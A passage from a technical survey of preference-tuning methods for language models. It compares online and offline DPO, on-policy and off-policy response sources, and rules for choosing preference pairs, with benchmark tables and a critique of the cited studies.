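| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

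Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on Math500, 30 on AlpacaEval 2 and 12 on Arena-Hard. Some of the maths gain could come from updating the reference policy, which the semi-online and online DPO runs did and the offline run didn't. Every chat run kept its reference policy fixed, so the chat gains can't be explained this way. GRPO scored close to online DPO on maths, and each method scored higher on one of the two chat benchmarks. Fresh responses therefore seem to matter more here than the choice between these two losses.

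The experiment can't show whether freshness or quality explains the result, because an updated copy of the model writes responses that are both closer to the current policy and better than before. Separating the two explanations requires tests like those by Tang and colleagues, which reorder the data or swap in a finished model's responses.

Fresh responses also help only with what the judge rewards. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both chat and maths raised it to 57.3 and also raised the AlpacaEval 2 score (judged here by GPT-4o) from 32.0 to 65.6.

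### What the judge contributes

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* compares offline and iterative DPO starting from the same preference dataset, and suggests that iterative DPO's advantage comes partly from its separate, explicit preference model. In offline DPO, the policy has to use the same parameters to learn preferences and write responses. Tang and colleagues found that their preference models ranked responses more accurately than policies of the same size, which makes this explanation plausible.

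The judge can't account for the whole gap, though. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiment, the same reward model labelled the offline and online responses, and online training still did much better. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* reports the same outcome in a summarisation experiment where the on-policy and off-policy runs also shared a reward model. That 2026 paper used Pythia and Llama 3 models, so it confirms the direction of the effect but not its size for the strongest current models.

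A weak judge can reverse the result. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* used a weak model to label preferences for Qwen2.5-3B. Its variant of DPO did consistently better offline, where the responses stayed close to those the weak model had been trained on. The reward model in Guo and colleagues' experiment may also have had trouble with unfamiliar responses.

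### How often to refresh the responses

Responses from a slightly older version of the model usually work too. Tang and colleagues shuffled the saved online data by different amounts and found that a little shuffling did no harm, while more shuffling lowered the win rate at the same KL divergence. For maths, Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed the sampling model only once every 100 updates, or 6,400 examples, without clearly hurting performance.

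On chat, the same interval was too unstable to use. Intervals of 5 and 10 came close to online training on AlpacaEval 2, though the interval of 10 was 7 points behind on Arena-Hard. The chat runs used $\beta=0.01$ instead of 0.1, which weakens the pull towards the reference policy, so a chat policy might move further in 100 updates than a maths policy. The chat and maths runs also used different optimiser settings, so $\beta$ may not be the only cause.

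Tajwar and colleagues found a much lower tolerance for stale responses. On Min Length, PPO learned more slowly when the policy wrote 256 responses at a time instead of 64. Each update used 64 responses, so none was more than three updates old when used. The number of updates is therefore a poor measure of freshness across experiments. The distance between the current policy and the one that wrote the responses is more informative. They tracked it as a KL divergence in their simplest task. When this distance grows quickly, training needs fresh responses sooner.

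Developers must also decide whether to refresh the reference policy. *BPO* (2024) argues that the penalty should keep the model close to the one that generated the current data, rather than to a fixed starting model. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on maths using online DPO with a fixed reference, the model sometimes collapsed into very short answers. Shorter answers were more often correct early in training, so the model could learn to prefer brevity itself. Refreshing the reference made collapse less likely, but the chat runs worked with a fixed reference, so refreshing isn't always necessary.

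### What it costs to regenerate them

Developers who run online DPO have to generate and label every new pair. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 steps to visibly change a model's behaviour. At 128 examples a step, that is about 256,000 examples, far more than one person could label, so online DPO normally relies on automatic judges.

Refreshing the sampler less often reduces waiting, but not the number of responses to generate. Suppose writing a batch takes 30 seconds and updating the model takes 10. If the two alternate, 100 updates take 4,000 seconds. With a refresh every 10 updates and enough hardware to write ten batches at once, they take 1,300 seconds. Refreshing every 100 updates would reduce this only to 1,030 seconds and require ten times as much hardware for generation. Moderate intervals therefore save most of the time that long ones would, and are safer for training. Lanchantin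 and colleagues used 32 graphics processors for training and 8 for running the models that supply it with data, so generation need not take up most of the hardware.

Using each response in several updates reduces the number of responses the model has to generate. Tajwar and colleagues found that when a model was repeatedly fine-tuned on its best responses, two updates per response worked better than one, but too much reuse made the results worse. PPO did about as well with eight updates as with one, which they attribute to PPO's limit on how much a response can affect the policy once its probability has changed a lot. DPO has no such limit, so the PPO result may not apply to it.

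Online training can finish sooner than offline training if it needs many fewer updates. On Min Length, on-policy DPO took 0.4 hours to reach the result that offline DPO reached in 1.3 hours, and PPO took 4.8 hours to reach a worse one. This task favours online training because it rewards short responses, so generation gets faster as the model learns. Chat training tends to make responses longer instead. This happened in Lanchantin and colleagues' online and semi-online runs because the reward model tended to give longer responses higher scores.

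Repeatedly generating new responses is most demanding for agents, because each attempt at a task can involve many searches and other actions. *OffSeeker* avoids this by using a single batch of the model's own attempts, but the model gets no feedback on mistakes it develops later.

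## When do other models' responses train it better?

A weak model's own responses may contain little worth learning from. Sun and colleagues (ICLR 2026) found that two of the three models in their main experiment at first did better when trained on other models' responses.

### Two sources over two rounds

The three models were Llama 3 8B Instruct, Zephyr 7B and Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters. Llama 3's developers had already trained it on human preferences, while Zephyr and Phi-2 had received only supervised fine-tuning on a chat dataset. Sun and colleagues gave each model two rounds of DPO and tried both off-policy and on-policy pairs in each round, for four sequences in total. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy pairs, the current model wrote two responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. PairRM labelled both kinds, so the differences in results can't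 be due to the labeller.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the gain from the latest round in brackets.

| First round | Second round | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Off-policy | – | 27.73 (+3.14) | 20.77 (+12.65) | 5.97 (+0.16) |
| On-policy | – | 34.04 (+9.45) | 13.70 (+5.58) | 4.21 (−1.60) |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.83 (+0.10) | 23.77 (+3.00) | 6.44 (+0.47) |
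| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.57 (+12.84) | 33.28 (+12.51) | 4.92 (−1.05) |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.36 (+2.32) | 22.22 (+8.52) | 5.73 (+1.52) |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.52 (+10.48) | 19.16 (+5.46) | 5.55 (+1.34) |

In the first round, Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback, while Zephyr gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback as from its own. After one round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr gained more from its own responses (12.51 points) than from a second round on UltraFeedback (3.00 points).

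Part of that reversal may come from repetition, because the second off-policy round used the same dataset as the first. All three models gained more from UltraFeedback after an on-policy round, when its pairs were new to them, than after an off-policy one. But repetition can't explain why training on Zephyr's own responses added 5.58 points before the UltraFeedback round and 12.51 after it.

Zephyr's short answers before DPO suggest one reason. They averaged 824 characters on AlpacaEval, and the model filled the blank in "She was wearing a ____ dress" with just "Red". Two samples from this model will rarely include a detailed answer for the judge to prefer. After the UltraFeedback round, its answers averaged 1,903 characters, so its own pairs could include detailed answers. This looks like the coverage problem in practice, although the length figures alone can't prove it.

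Phi-2's results are much less certain. A win rate of about 5% on 805 instructions has a sampling error of roughly 0.8 points, so most of the model's gains and losses could be due to chance.

### Variety first, quality later

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the *preference injection* stage, the model has learned little about what the judge rewards and rarely produces it, so it needs varied responses to train on. In the *preference fine-tuning* stage, the model can already write good responses and benefits more from training on high-quality ones. By their account, Llama 3 was in the second stage throughout, Phi-2 stayed in the first, and Zephyr moved from the first to the second during its round on UltraFeedback.

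UltraFeedback's responses differ from Zephyr's own in origin, variety and quality. To separate the effects of these differences, Sun and colleagues built a control dataset in which Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote both responses in every pair. These responses are off-policy for Zephyr but, like Zephyr's own, come from a single model. The prompts and the labeller stayed the same.

| Who wrote the pairs | Zephyr's gain, starting from SFT | Zephyr's gain, after a round on UltraFeedback |
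|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's models | +12.65 | +3.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | +5.41 | +8.55 |
| Zephyr | +5.58 | +12.51 |

Llama 3's responses were better than UltraFeedback's. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, random Llama 3 responses had a length-controlled win rate of 58.8% against UltraFeedback's *chosen* responses. Yet in the first round, training on Llama 3's responses improved Zephyr less than half as much as training on UltraFeedback. Something other than average quality must have made UltraFeedback more useful in that round.

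It is less clear whether Zephyr benefited from the variety in UltraFeedback's pairs. Sun and colleagues measure the diversity of pairs by the difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses, averaged over pairs and tracked during training. The difference fluctuated widely for UltraFeedback and stayed near zero for Llama 3's pairs. But two responses with the same content can differ greatly in log-probability if one is longer, and two with different content can have the same log-probability. UltraFeedback also often pairs a strong model with a weak one, so its better response should be easier to identify than the better of two samples from Llama 3. Zephyr may have benefited from this clearer contrast instead, as *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* would predict.

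Response quality alone also doesn't explain the second-round results. Zephyr's own responses gave a higher length-controlled win rate than Llama 3's (33.3% against 29.3%), although Llama 3 was the stronger model at that point. The raw win rates were almost equal, at 36.9% and 37.0%, so the advantage of Zephyr's own responses depends on the correction for length.

### A test for choosing the source

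Sun and colleagues propose a test, the boundary measurement algorithm, to decide which stage a model is in before training it:

1. For each prompt, take two responses from the current model and two from the off-policy dataset.
2. Have the judge compare each of the model's responses with each of the outside ones, which makes four comparisons.
3. Count the wins for each source over all prompts.
4. If the outside responses won more often, train on them. Otherwise, train on the model's own.

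They ran the test on 2,000 prompts, or 8,000 comparisons, and estimate that it takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO training. Before DPO, Zephyr's responses won 40% of the comparisons, so the test correctly selected UltraFeedback.

The justification starts from an ideal text distribution $\pi_G$ whose log-probabilities act as rewards:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

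The goal is to train on whichever source is closer to $\pi_G$. Sun and colleagues estimate closeness by how often a source's probabilities rank two responses in the same order as the judge does. They can't compute probabilities for UltraFeedback's mixture of models, so they assume that each source assigns higher probability to its own responses than to the other source's. Under this assumption, the current model's ranking matches the judge's exactly when the judge prefers the current model's response, so the rate of agreement equals the share of comparisons that the current model wins. The assumption held for the current model in 84% to 97% of comparisons.

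However, ranking responses in the same order is only weak evidence that two policies are close. A policy that gives two responses probabilities of 60% and 40% ranks them the same way as one that gives them 99% and 1%. The final test also doesn't measure variety, even though the first stage supposedly requires it.

The paper's formula for the resulting *boundary score* contradicts the algorithm. It divides the off-policy wins by all wins, and the accompanying text recommends varied off-policy data when the score is below 0.5. The algorithm recommends off-policy data when those responses win *more* than half the time. The reported scores make sense only as the on-policy share of wins, since otherwise Phi-2 would beat UltraFeedback's models 77% of the time and Llama 3 would lose to them. Read that way, they are:

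| Starting point | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| After an off-policy round | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| After an on-policy round | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The test picked the better source in 14 of these 15 cases. It failed for Zephyr after an on-policy round, where the score of 0.58 favoured Zephyr's own responses but UltraFeedback produced the larger gain, 8.52 points against 5.46. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's responses, which had a win rate of only 46% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. That would mean PairRM had overrated them. But the two figures could both be right, because they describe the GPT-4 Turbo comparison as using UltraFeedback's chosen responses, while the boundary score also counts wins over the rejected ones.

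The boundary test's 14 correct results out of 15 are also weaker evidence than they seem, because nine of the cases involve Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia, for which off-policy data always worked better, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. A cruder rule, based only on the model's length-controlled win rate at the start of the round, would have sorted all 15 cases correctly. That rate was above 20% in all four cases where on-policy data worked better and below 14% in the other 11, so any threshold between those figures would have worked. A threshold chosen after seeing the results shouldn't be adopted, but its fit means the experiments can't show that the boundary test does more than identify weak models.

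Choosing the recommended source doesn't guarantee stable training either. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with SLiC-HF, another loss for training on preference pairs. After an off-policy round, they trained Llama 3 on on-policy data, as the test indicated, and its win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7%. With DPO, the same sequence had raised the win rate by almost 13 points.

### Does the better pool simply win?

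In practice, applying the boundary test means training on whichever pool of responses the judge prefers. That rule explains most of Sun and colleagues' results without referring to stages.

The control dataset is the main exception. Llama 3's score of 0.62 before DPO means PairRM preferred its responses to UltraFeedback's, as GPT-4 Turbo did. Developers who used the same contest to choose between these two pools for Zephyr's first round would have picked Llama 3's responses and gained 5.41 points instead of 12.65. *Olmo 3* reports a similar problem. Upgrading the models that wrote the responses brought no improvement over the older preference data until the developers also paid attention to the gap between chosen and rejected responses. A better pool seems to help only if its pairs still contain a useful contrast.

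As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, the stages also depend on the judge and the off-policy dataset. Llama 3 8B is in the second stage because it beats the older models in UltraFeedback. Against responses from a leading 2026 model, it would probably lose most comparisons, which would put it back in the first stage. The stage therefore describes how a model compares with a particular pool of responses, not how far its training has progressed. All five models tested have 8 billion parameters or fewer and date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiments give little guidance on where the boundary lies for current models.

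More recent evidence for on-policy data has a similar limitation. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) trained EuroLLM-9B on preference pairs in seven European languages, using either its own responses or those of aya-3B, a model a third of its size. It concludes that EuroLLM's own responses worked better because of their origin, not their quality. But aya-3B is also the weaker model, scoring 48.4 on the Danish benchmarks to EuroLLM's 65.0, so the comparison changes both the origin and the quality of the responses. The gap was also small. Training on all the languages together produced an average gain across languages of about 0.4 points with EuroLLM's own responses and 0.2 with aya-3B's.

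### Mixing the two sources

Developers can combine sources. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) first compared the sources on different kinds of AlpacaEval 2 instructions, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On-policy training raised the win rate by 5.7 points more than off-policy training on maths and by 7.0 points more on coding. Off-policy training did better by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 points on personal recommendations.

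Their explanation is that a model's own responses help most when answers are objectively right or wrong, while open-ended requests benefit from the range of answers from several models. The maths result agrees with Yan and colleagues, who found that on-policy pairs worked best on maths problems. The evidence on open-ended tasks is weaker, because even a category with 200 of the 805 instructions would have a standard error of about three points, which is as large as the gaps on writing and recommendations. The maths and coding figures are based on a judge's preferences, so they don't directly measure how many answers were correct.

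Despite these results, SIMPLEMIX takes half its pairs from each source regardless of task. The table compares this mixture with each source alone, using the same number of pairs each time. It gives length-controlled win rates for two starting models and two off-policy datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

| Training pairs | Tulu 3 8B SFT, UltraFeedback | Tulu 3 8B SFT, HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer2 |
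|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 8.5 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Off-policy | 14.2 | 14.7 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| On-policy | 15.2 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| Half of each | 20.6 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 29.1 |

The mixture came first in every column and had the highest average over eight other benchmarks. But the paper's headline gain of 6.03 points over single-source training matches only the Tulu results; the average gain for Llama 3.1 was 3.0 points. Li and Khashabi tried other proportions on UltraFeedback, and equal shares worked best for both models.

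The on-policy and off-policy rows are hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' results. Llama 3 8B gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback, but Llama 3.1 8B gained slightly less from its own responses than from UltraFeedback. The two experiments used different judges and training settings, so the better source of responses for one model may not be better for a closely related model in another setup.

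Li and Khashabi also tested whether variety alone could explain the mixture's success. They made Llama 3.1's own responses more varied by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, or by prompting for a different answer each time. Neither helped, because the responses got worse as they became more varied. The win rate was 26.9% at a temperature of 1, 26.2% at 3 and 21.4% with the prompts. The mixture's responses also had a much higher average reward than any of these sets, so its advantage may come as much from quality as from variety. Keeping only the best 40% of UltraFeedback's pairs, as scored by a reward model, and mixing them with an equal number of on-policy pairs improved the result further, which supports this interpretation.

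### Pairing a model's response with an outside one

SIMPLEMIX combines whole pairs from each source, whereas He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, mixed the sources within each pair. For every instruction, they collected four responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT and four from other open models, and a larger Llama model scored them. They built several datasets of equal size with the same distribution of score gaps. The best dataset paired one of the model's own responses with each of the four outside ones, and either could be the chosen response. Training on it gave an average benchmark score 1.38 points higher than training on purely off-policy pairs and 2.56 points higher than training on purely on-policy pairs.

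Scores were lower when one source always supplied the chosen response. The starting model averaged 16.9 across three benchmarks, and training on the mixed pairs raised this to 29.4. Always choosing the model's own response raised it to only 23.4, and always choosing the outside response lowered it to 15.9.

He and colleagues suspect that the model learned to recognise the source instead of the quality. Curci and colleagues found this kind of shortcut in data from single pairs of models, and balancing the sources can remove it. For example, 80% of the model's own responses and 20% of outside ones might use headings. If the model's own response is always chosen, headings alone predict the label 80% of the time. If each source wins half the pairs and the judge ignores headings, headings predict the label no better than chance. If the model's own responses won only 23% of pairs, as Phi-2's did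 against UltraFeedback, headings would predict the label 66% of the time. Mixing therefore works best between sources of similar quality.

Curci and colleagues add that these shortcuts can remain within a single subject even when they cancel out overall. For example, one source might use more headings in maths and fewer in coding, and a model can learn a separate shortcut for each. Checking only the dataset's overall averages would miss this.

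Training on pairs with outside responses as chosen and the model's own as rejected doesn't always fail, though. Pan et al. used such pairs in their online experiment, and their model improved. He et al. selected high-scoring responses for one side and low-scoring ones for the other, which may have widened the score gaps. In a separate test, they found that very wide gaps hurt performance.

### From Tulu 3 to current recipes

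Developers of open models have trained on mixtures since at least 2024. *Tulu 3* (2024) updates the UltraFeedback pipeline with newer models and GPT-4o as the judge. Its developers also added pairs that they call on-policy, in which the SFT model writes one response and another model writes the other. He and colleagues got their best results with the same kind of pair. In the Tulu 3 developers' tests, including these pairs gave a higher benchmark average than purely off-policy data.

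The set they label on-policy has only 19,444 pairs, about 7% of the 271,409 used for the 8-billion-parameter model, while the off-policy set built from the same group of prompts has 96,911. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, replacing just 10% of the data with on-policy responses also produced a clear gain. Neither result shows that 7% or 10% is the best share, and Li and Khashabi's tests favoured 50%.

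*Tulu 3* also gives evidence that an off-policy pool can become outdated. Its final mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.3 points at 70 billion. *Tulu 3* suggests that the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from weaker models. The final mixture also had more prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the responses' age. In a closer test, keeping the prompts from existing datasets but regenerating the responses and labels with the new pipeline also improved the results.

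Later projects have adapted the recipe. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), the report on a family of Hebrew models, describes adding on-policy examples to Tulu 3's preference data. Some of these examples target the model's tendency to switch from the user's language to that of a long web-search result. The developers sampled responses with an extra instruction to answer in the right language, then removed the instruction from the training pair. A general off-policy dataset would be unlikely to contain this mistake, because the mistake comes from the model's own behaviour with tools.

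Other developers choose the source of responses by task. For writing, *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling responses from models and ranking them with an in-house reward model. For precise instructions, such as length limits, people built and labelled the pairs. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes building a separate DPO dataset for each of two model sizes, which makes sense if the value of a pair depends on the model being trained. These reports don't compare their recipes with purely on-policy or off-policy training.

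Relying on other models can also transfer unintended preferences. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) examined cases where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the one Tulu 3's base model favoured. DPO moved Tulu 3's choices towards GPT-4o's by 8 percentage points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. GPT-4o labelled the pairs and a pool of other models wrote most of the responses, so the shift could have come from the labels or the responses. Training on the model's own responses would remove the pool's influence, but an outside judge could still pass on its preferences.

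## How many candidates, how varied, and which pair to keep?

Developers who have settled on a source of responses still have to decide how many candidates to draw for each prompt, how varied to make them, and which two to train on. Suppose a model writes 20 responses to a prompt and a reward model gives them these scores:

0, 3, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 11

The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 2.3. The usual rule, *best-versus-worst*, pairs the 11 with the 0 and discards the other 18 responses.

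### Rejection sampling

When DPO was new, developers mostly trained on existing preference datasets. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, proposed RSO, which draws candidates from the SFT model and filters them until they resemble draws from the ideal policy. The ideal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. RSO gets the same weighting by accepting each candidate with probability

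$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the candidates not yet accepted. In the example with $\beta=2$, RSO always accepts the 11. It accepts a 9 with a probability of 37%, an 8 with 22%, a 7 with 14% and the 0 with 0.4%. Once the 11 is in, the highest remaining score is 9 or less, so the next pass is more lenient. RSO repeats this until it has enough responses. A very large $\beta$ accepts everything, which leaves the SFT model's own distribution, while a $\beta$ near zero accepts only the top scorers.

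Liu and colleagues drew 64 candidates per prompt, kept eight, split them into four pairs and had a reward model label each pair. DPO has the same optimum for any sampler that covers every response, so they go too far when they argue that estimating the ideal policy properly requires pairs drawn from that policy. With limited data, though, it makes sense to compare responses that a good policy would generate.

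The table gives win rates against the reference answers in the fine-tuning data, with PaLM 2-L as the judge. All models were trained with the DPO loss. The small policy has 770 million parameters, and the large one is T5-XXL.

| Source of the pairs | Summaries, small | Summaries, large | Dialogue, small | Dialogue, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human-labelled dataset | 67.7 | 85.0 | 24.0 | 52.8 |
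| SFT model | 69.0 | 85.7 | 39.6 | 66.8 |
| SFT model, filtered by RSO | 71.9 | 86.0 | 41.0 | 70.3 |

On dialogue, most of the gain came from replacing the dataset with the model's own responses and a reward model's labels. Filtering added 0.3 to 3.5 points. It made a bigger difference in human evaluation. When raters picked the best of three summaries, they chose the RSO model's 48% of the time, the dataset-trained model's 21% and the unfiltered model's 10%.

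The larger pool helped only because RSO selected from it. On summaries, splitting all 64 unfiltered candidates into pairs gave a win rate of 68.8%, hardly better than the 68.5% from eight candidates. A knockout tournament among the 64, which pairs winners with winners, reached 71.1%, close to RSO's result.

RSO's samples also came from a policy that favors high-reward responses less strongly than the optimum of the DPO loss does. Liu and colleagues used $\beta=0.5$ for filtering but 0.05 in the loss, so filtering multiplies probabilities by $e^{2r}$, while the loss's optimum multiplies them by $e^{20r}$. Filtering with 0.5 worked better than filtering with 0.05, so relying less on the reward model in the filter evidently helped more than matching the theory.

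### Best against worst, or best against random?

In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) replaced the random acceptance step with a simpler rule that keeps every pair whose reward gap is above a threshold. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B model. Their middle threshold, about 1.7, would keep 106 of the 190 possible pairs in the example. They compared this rule with best-versus-worst and with *best-versus-random*, which uses a random other candidate as the rejected response.

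The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness data and from WebGPT, a question-answering dataset. GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and judged win rates on 300 questions from the original AlpacaEval.

| Pairs | Anthropic, MT-Bench | Anthropic, AlpacaEval | WebGPT, MT-Bench | WebGPT, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 5.12 | 60.2 | 5.12 | 60.2 |
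| Best-versus-random | 5.07 | 70.0 | 5.04 | 69.9 |
| Best-versus-worst | 5.34 | 72.5 | 5.24 | 69.2 |
| All pairs above the threshold | 5.49 | 74.2 | 5.24 | 72.3 |

Best-versus-worst did better on MT-Bench with both sets of prompts. The order varies across the AlpacaEval results, each of which has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so they don't establish which method is better. Khaki and colleagues suggest that a rejected response picked at random is sometimes good, which makes the training signal noisy. The threshold rule had or tied for the highest score in every column, although on the Anthropic prompts it also had about three times as many pairs. With only one pair per prompt, it still had the highest MT-Bench score.

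No threshold was best in every setting. Lowering it roughly doubled the number of pairs and raised the AlpacaEval score from 74.2% to 79.7% on the Anthropic prompts. On WebGPT, with a stronger reward model than the one in the table, the same change lowered the score from 74.9% to 67.6%.

Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, but *Ada-RS* (2026) still uses a form of rejection sampling to choose DPO pairs that teach a model when extended reasoning is worthwhile.

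### When the worst response is too bad

With best-versus-worst pairing, drawing more candidates makes the chosen response better and the rejected one worse. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that drawing more candidates stops helping surprisingly early. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, scored by the reward model ArmoRM. The starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 23.8% on AlpacaEval 2. The last column gives the expected position of the lowest score if scores follow a normal distribution.

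| Candidates per prompt | Win rate, best-versus-worst | Lowest score, in standard deviations below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 45.2 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 46.9 | 1.9 |
| 60 | 43.0 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 43.1 | 2.7 |
| 400 | 42.0 | 3.0 |

To find out which response was responsible, Xiao and colleagues chose pairs by their position in the score distribution. For each prompt, they calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores, and took the responses scoring closest to $\mu$, $\mu\pm\sigma$ and $\mu\pm2\sigma$, along with the highest and lowest. They trained a separate model on each combination. The table gives win rates with 400 candidates per prompt.

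| Rejected response | Chosen: highest | Chosen: $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| $\mu$ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4 | – |

In the example list, $\mu-2\sigma$ is 2.4, so this rule rejects the response that scored 3 instead of the one that scored 0. The highest score, 11, is also the closest to $\mu+2\sigma$, so the chosen response stays the same.

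Xiao and colleagues trained four models with 200 candidates per prompt, and pairing a chosen response at $\mu+2\sigma$ with a rejected one at $\mu-2\sigma$ gave the best result in most cases. They call $\mu-2\sigma$ crucial, but when the highest-scoring response was chosen, rejecting an average response worked almost as well. Rejecting the worst response, or one nearly as good as the chosen one, hurt performance.

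This is consistent with the advantage Khaki and colleagues found for best-versus-worst. The lowest of 16 normally distributed scores averages about $1.8\sigma$ below the mean, so with 16 candidates the two rules reject similar responses.

### Why extremes might hurt

Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring of many candidates gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting. They also give a theoretical reason why more candidates can weaken the learning signal. The expected gap between the highest and lowest scores grows from about $2.3\sigma$ with 5 candidates to about $5.9\sigma$ with 400, and if this gap goes into the DPO loss, the sigmoid flattens out.

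But a pair's weight depends on implicit rewards, not on the reward model's scores, as the gradient in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) also shows. A large score gap can therefore weaken the signal only by making the pair easier to separate.

Another possible explanation is that the worst of 400 responses contains a kind of failure that the model produces less than 1% of the time, such as switching language halfway through. As with other unlikely rejected responses, lowering its probability does little to improve the model's usual answers. A response at $\mu-\sigma$ is more likely to contain an ordinary weakness. The loss curves fit both explanations.

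### How many candidates are worth drawing?

Estimating $\mu-2\sigma$ reliably takes many candidates, so Xiao and colleagues also propose a rule that needs fewer. It uses the best of all $n$ candidates as the chosen response and the worst of five drawn at random as the rejected one. In the example, the rejected response is the one that scored 0 only a quarter of the time. With 400 candidates, the rejected response is the lowest-scoring of them all in only about 1% of cases.

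They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, although under a normal distribution it lies on average at $\mu-1.2\sigma$. The results above suggest this gap hardly matters. With the new rule, win rates generally kept rising up to 200 candidates, except for Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose win rate fell slightly between 100 and 200.

The gains look small given how many more responses they require. With 400 candidates and $\mu-2\sigma$ as the rejected position, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached 49.1%, compared with 45.2% for ordinary best-versus-worst with five. But Xiao and colleagues also list a previously published score of 48.2% for DPO on the same model with five candidates. Compared with that score, using 400 candidates adds about a point, and for 60,000 prompts it would require 24 million responses instead of 300,000. Moving from two candidates to five added 13 points. The simplified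 best-of-K theory also predicts diminishing returns, because the best candidate moves away from the average more and more slowly as $K$ grows.

Developers can also sample more responses for some prompts than for others. *BEACON* (2025) starts with three responses per prompt and stops sampling when the scores so far suggest that another response isn't worth the compute, up to a limit of 16. It therefore uses less compute on prompts whose responses are all about equally good than on prompts whose scores vary widely.

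More recent selection rules use the policy as well as the scores. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the pair with the largest product of quality gap and estimated gradient weight. A pair with a gap of 4 and a weight of 0.4 scores 1.6, so it beats a pair with a gap of 10 whose weight is only 0.1 because the policy already separates its two responses well. If all weights were at their initial value of 1/2, the rule would pick the best and worst responses.

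It isn't clear that pair-selection rules are worth using in online training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests them in online DPO with the prompts, labelling budget and amount of training held fixed, and finds that random selection is hard to beat. In that setting, the rule decides which pair to send to a labeller, whereas best-versus-worst assumes that a reward model has already scored every candidate.

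### Three kinds of variety

"Diverse data" can refer to three things. Variety *within a pair* is the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. Variety *across candidates* is the range of responses the sampler produces for a prompt. Variety *in the output* is the range of responses the model gives after training. Having one kind of variety doesn't guarantee another. For example, a sampler might answer a request for a combat sport with boxing, judo and karate. If the reward model always scores boxing slightly higher than the others, every chosen response will be about boxing, and the trained model may name nothing else.

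*DIVE* (2025) reports that, in preliminary experiments, the variety of the responses selected for training significantly affected the variety of the output, while the variety of the whole pool did not. Its method therefore removes extreme outliers that are likely to be poor, then selects responses that differ from each other.

Variety across candidates can still help training in other ways, as Zephyr's early gains from UltraFeedback may show. Less variety in wording also doesn't always mean fewer useful answers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* finds that preference-tuned models vary their words and syntax less than SFT or base models, but give a larger number of distinct answers that meet a quality threshold. This is because more of their answers meet the threshold, not because those answers differ more from each other.

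### What temperature can change

The simplest way to vary the candidates is to change the sampling temperature $T$. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to 81%, 14% and 5%, and a temperature of 1.5 changes them to 59%, 25% and 16%.

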